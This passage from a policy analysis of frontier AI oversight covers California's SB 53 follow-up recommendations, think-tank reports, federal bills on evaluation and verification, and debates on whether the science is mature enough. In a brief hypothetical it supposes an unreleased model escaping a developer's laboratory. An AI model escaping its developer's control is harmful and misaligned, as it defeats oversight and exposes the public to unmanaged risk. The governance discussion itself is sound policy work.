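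| Companies with a duty to write a framework | Group revenue above $500 million | Large investment in AI research would also qualify |
| AI that designs its own successor | No limit | State power to cap its development and use |

The row on research investment comes from a reaction by AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). In the same collection, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says the report calls for evaluators embedded in companies and for state power to require corrective action.

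These recommendations don't change SB 53 unless the legislature amends it. Their effect on audits would depend on what the baseline contains. If every framework had to state a measurable limit for each risk, auditors would have a criterion that SB 53 doesn't give them. Requiring frameworks only to discuss thresholds would add almost nothing.

The report also leaves the legislature to decide who pays and selects the verifiers, according to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI. EU law let X choose its auditor, so X could replace the one that had failed it. A developer couldn't do the same if the state assigned its verifier.

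Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 26 November that Governor Newsom, who leaves office in January, was "ready to go" on new laws but had not called a special session, and that legislative leaders had not committed to one. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

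Two other deadlines don't depend on new legislation. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. By 1 December 2027 it must meet a second set of duties, which probably concern the state's new registry of AI auditors. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the legislation had separate standards for checking whether an AI system meets California law and whether it substantially exceeds it. If the agency keeps that distinction, only the second check would come close to an adequacy assessment, because the law requires so little.

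### The Carnegie and American Enterprise Institute reports

Eight days before California's announcement, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published Scott Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The title comes from an approach first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it. Governments then check the companies' claims.

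Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They think SB 53 should produce evidence that helps legislators write better rules later.

Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. No Californian agency can set that level by regulation, but the state could publish advice, sue over a framework with very little detail, or amend SB 53. Singer and colleagues also write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", which gives SB 53 too much credit, since the Act provides officials with no audit report to read.

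John Bailey puts more weight on the limits of regulation in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", and values it because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

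The two reports agree that disclosure should come first. Bailey's point about speed is a much weaker argument against verification than against fixed thresholds, because an auditor can check a developer's current promise however often it changes.

Governments may find it hard to keep expertise, as the Carnegie report's list of contributors illustrates. One member of the writing group has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

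### Federal proposals

Three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to the news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how much they would leave to developers:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. A developer's own framework would probably remain the main thing to audit it against.
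- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A framework would then matter mostly as evidence in the application.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could compare a framework with what they see staff doing.

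None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit and California could still set a baseline. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's plan or treat it as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). OpenAI has also endorsed basing a national standard on the model the state laws share, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

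*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers still write and publish their own frameworks, but that the frameworks be required to meet federal standards. The government would do most of the checking and accredit private verifiers to help. In the final phase, the government would assign a verifier for each type of risk, and what the verifiers learned would inform the next revision of the standards.

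Under this plan, Birch's auditor could report that a company's framework is inadequate, not just that the company broke it. The plan would also be expensive, because the government would need its own specialists from the start. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that private firms could gradually take over the work if the government approves them and can step in when they fail. ARI would let federal law override state law only if the federal law were strong, and only for the specific functions Congress had chosen to take on.

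Companies have proposed setting some standards themselves. In October, the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. A common test would let auditors compare companies, but developers could agree on one that suits all of them.

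### European and international standards

The technical standard that could eventually replace the EU Code does not exist yet. Europe's standards bodies have concentrated instead on the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Until they produce a standard for the most capable models, auditors have to work out for themselves what counts as "state of the art", with whatever help the AI Office provides.

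The closest international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, *Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), which requires an organisation to set criteria for AI risks, assign responsibilities and carry out internal audits. Companies can already hire independent certifiers to check whether they meet it. Certification could give an auditor useful evidence about governance, but the organisation chooses its own risk criteria, so Birch could be certified with its limit of 90.

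Governments may take a long time to agree on anything more specific. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills with rules abroad, finds that governments broadly agree on the outline of frontier AI regulation but disagree on definitions and scope, and warns that such details have often held up legislation. For example, some rules refer to "catastrophic risk" and others to "systemic risk", and a test written for one might ignore harms that the other covers.

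### Is the science too immature?

Many objections to fixed standards concern the state of the science. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers it practical in principle to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough. Lorica also doubts that a ban on AI self-improvement could work without a clear definition, since it is unclear whether a coding agent that speeds up a training pipeline would count.

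Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about outside evaluators' independence and the state of their science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI give them more work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) favours developing evaluation science, best practice and tools alongside longer-term standards. If a government wrote a poor test into law too early, companies might spend their effort passing it instead of finding a better one.

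The objection is much stronger for biology than for security. Nobody has a settled method for turning a virology score into a probability of attack, but security engineers have decades of experience with encryption, access logs and deadlines for reviewing alerts, so a government could set minimum standards for these now. For biology, it could require each developer to set and defend its own measurable limit. It could also attach an expiry date to any number it sets itself.

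Waiting doesn't guarantee that frameworks will improve either. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks may be better understood as tools for internal use than for outside accountability, partly because their discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the Act sets no minimum standard for frameworks, so a company could comply by admitting that it does essentially nothing. That probably overstates the problem, because the Act requires "protocols".

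Other critics think regulators focus too narrowly on frontier models. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't manage the risk alone. A hospital can limit what a model can access on its network, but it can't do anything about an unreleased model that escapes from a developer's laboratory.

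Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that governments can feasibly regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that structural features of development at the global frontier weaken traditional regulatory approaches. This is a serious problem for any limit that slows down only the companies within one government's reach. It is less of a problem for verification, which a developer can undergo without holding back a model.

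Better science also wouldn't settle how much risk to accept, a decision that current laws leave to developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the gaps in the UK's approach and puts defining the harms and the acceptable risks first.
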